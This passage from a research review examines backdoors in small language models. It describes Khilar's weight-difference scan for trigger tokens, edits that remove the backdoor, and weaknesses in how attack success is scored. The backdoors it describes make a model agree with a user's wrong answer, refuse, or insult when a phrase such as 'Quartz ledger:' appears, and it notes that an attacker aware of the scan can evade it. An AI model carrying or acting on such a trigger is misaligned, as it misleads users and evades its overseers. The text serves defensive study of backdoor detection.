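Khilar's method finds the trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same starting point. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it asks how strongly the difference $\Delta W$ acts on that token:

$$s(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|$$

Here $x_k$ is the layer's usual input for token $k$, measured on the trusted base model. The raw scores are nearly useless because those from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average for several clean fine-tunes, and returns the token with the highest result in the early layers.

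The test backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, the top token was part of the trigger phrase.

This shows that a backdoor can leave a specific mark in the weight change, much as the idea of a removable direction would suggest. But the backdoor doesn't necessarily depend on that mark. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Further tests indicated that the behaviour was stored redundantly across roughly the first eight layers.

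Khilar found an edit that usually worked: removing the recovered token's direction from the weights of the first six layers cut average attack success from 100% to 14% across 17 models. The edit probably stops those layers from reading the token rather than undoing what the attacker trained. In a separate comparison, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well, leaving 5% attack success against 10% for the edit.

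The method has been tested only on models with at most half a billion weights and on backdoors that all have the same effect. An attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. A recognisable weight change also does not show whether backdoored and clean networks sit in separate loss basins, since two networks can differ in this way with or without a barrier between them.

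### What attack success misses in text

An image classifier outputs one label, so it is easy to check whether a repaired network gives the correct one. A language model can give many good and bad answers, but the attack success rate usually counts only one kind of bad answer.

Some backdoors make a model refuse every triggered request. Kim, Lampos and Drayson score this attack by searching the model's responses for phrases such as "sorry" and "I do not". If the repaired model answers "Unfortunately, this is beyond me", the search finds no match and the attack counts as a failure, even though the user still gets no help. The attack would also count as a failure if the model produced gibberish.

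The search can also count a normal response as a successful attack. For example, a letter of apology may be counted as a refusal because it contains the word "sorry". Comparing the success rates with and without the trigger helps identify these errors. After NEEDLE, one insult backdoor in Gemma had a 3% success rate on both triggered and untriggered prompts, so those successes are probably not due to the backdoor. For one refusal backdoor in Qwen, the rates were 11.5% with the trigger and 1.5% without it, which suggests that some of the backdoor survived.

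Kim, Lampos and Drayson define successful removal as making the model answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. This is a sensible goal, but their benchmarks test the model's ability only on prompts without the trigger. A direct test would give the repaired model the same requests with and without the trigger and compare how useful the answers are.

The agent experiments by Huang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by checking whether the harmful action happened. But the original attack's success rate would still miss the rerouted backdoors, because their triggers now set off a different action.

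A method that lowers attack success can also harm the model's ordinary behaviour. When Khilar subtracted a weight vector for agreeing with users in general, attack success fell to 3%, but accuracy on untriggered questions fell from 87% to 67%.

### The missing barrier measurement

No one seems to have published a measurement of clean loss along a path between a clean large language model and a backdoored one. The closest evidence comes from model merging. Arora and colleagues found high clean accuracy halfway between clean and backdoored copies of BERT, but accuracy at one point does not measure the loss along the whole path.

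Other work suggests a barrier is unlikely between models fine-tuned from the same weights. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on linear connectivity to mix a standard chat model with one trained to reason at length. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) notes that a model's output is roughly linear in its weights close enough to the starting point. If that holds along the whole line between two models, there can't be a loss barrier between them, for the same reason as in the linear classifier.

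In the layers that Khilar measured, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoored model that close to its starting point is still within the linear region.

Khilar's models would suit the test well because they include clean and backdoored fine-tunes of the same base model. Repeating the test on models with several billion weights would then show whether the result depends on model size.
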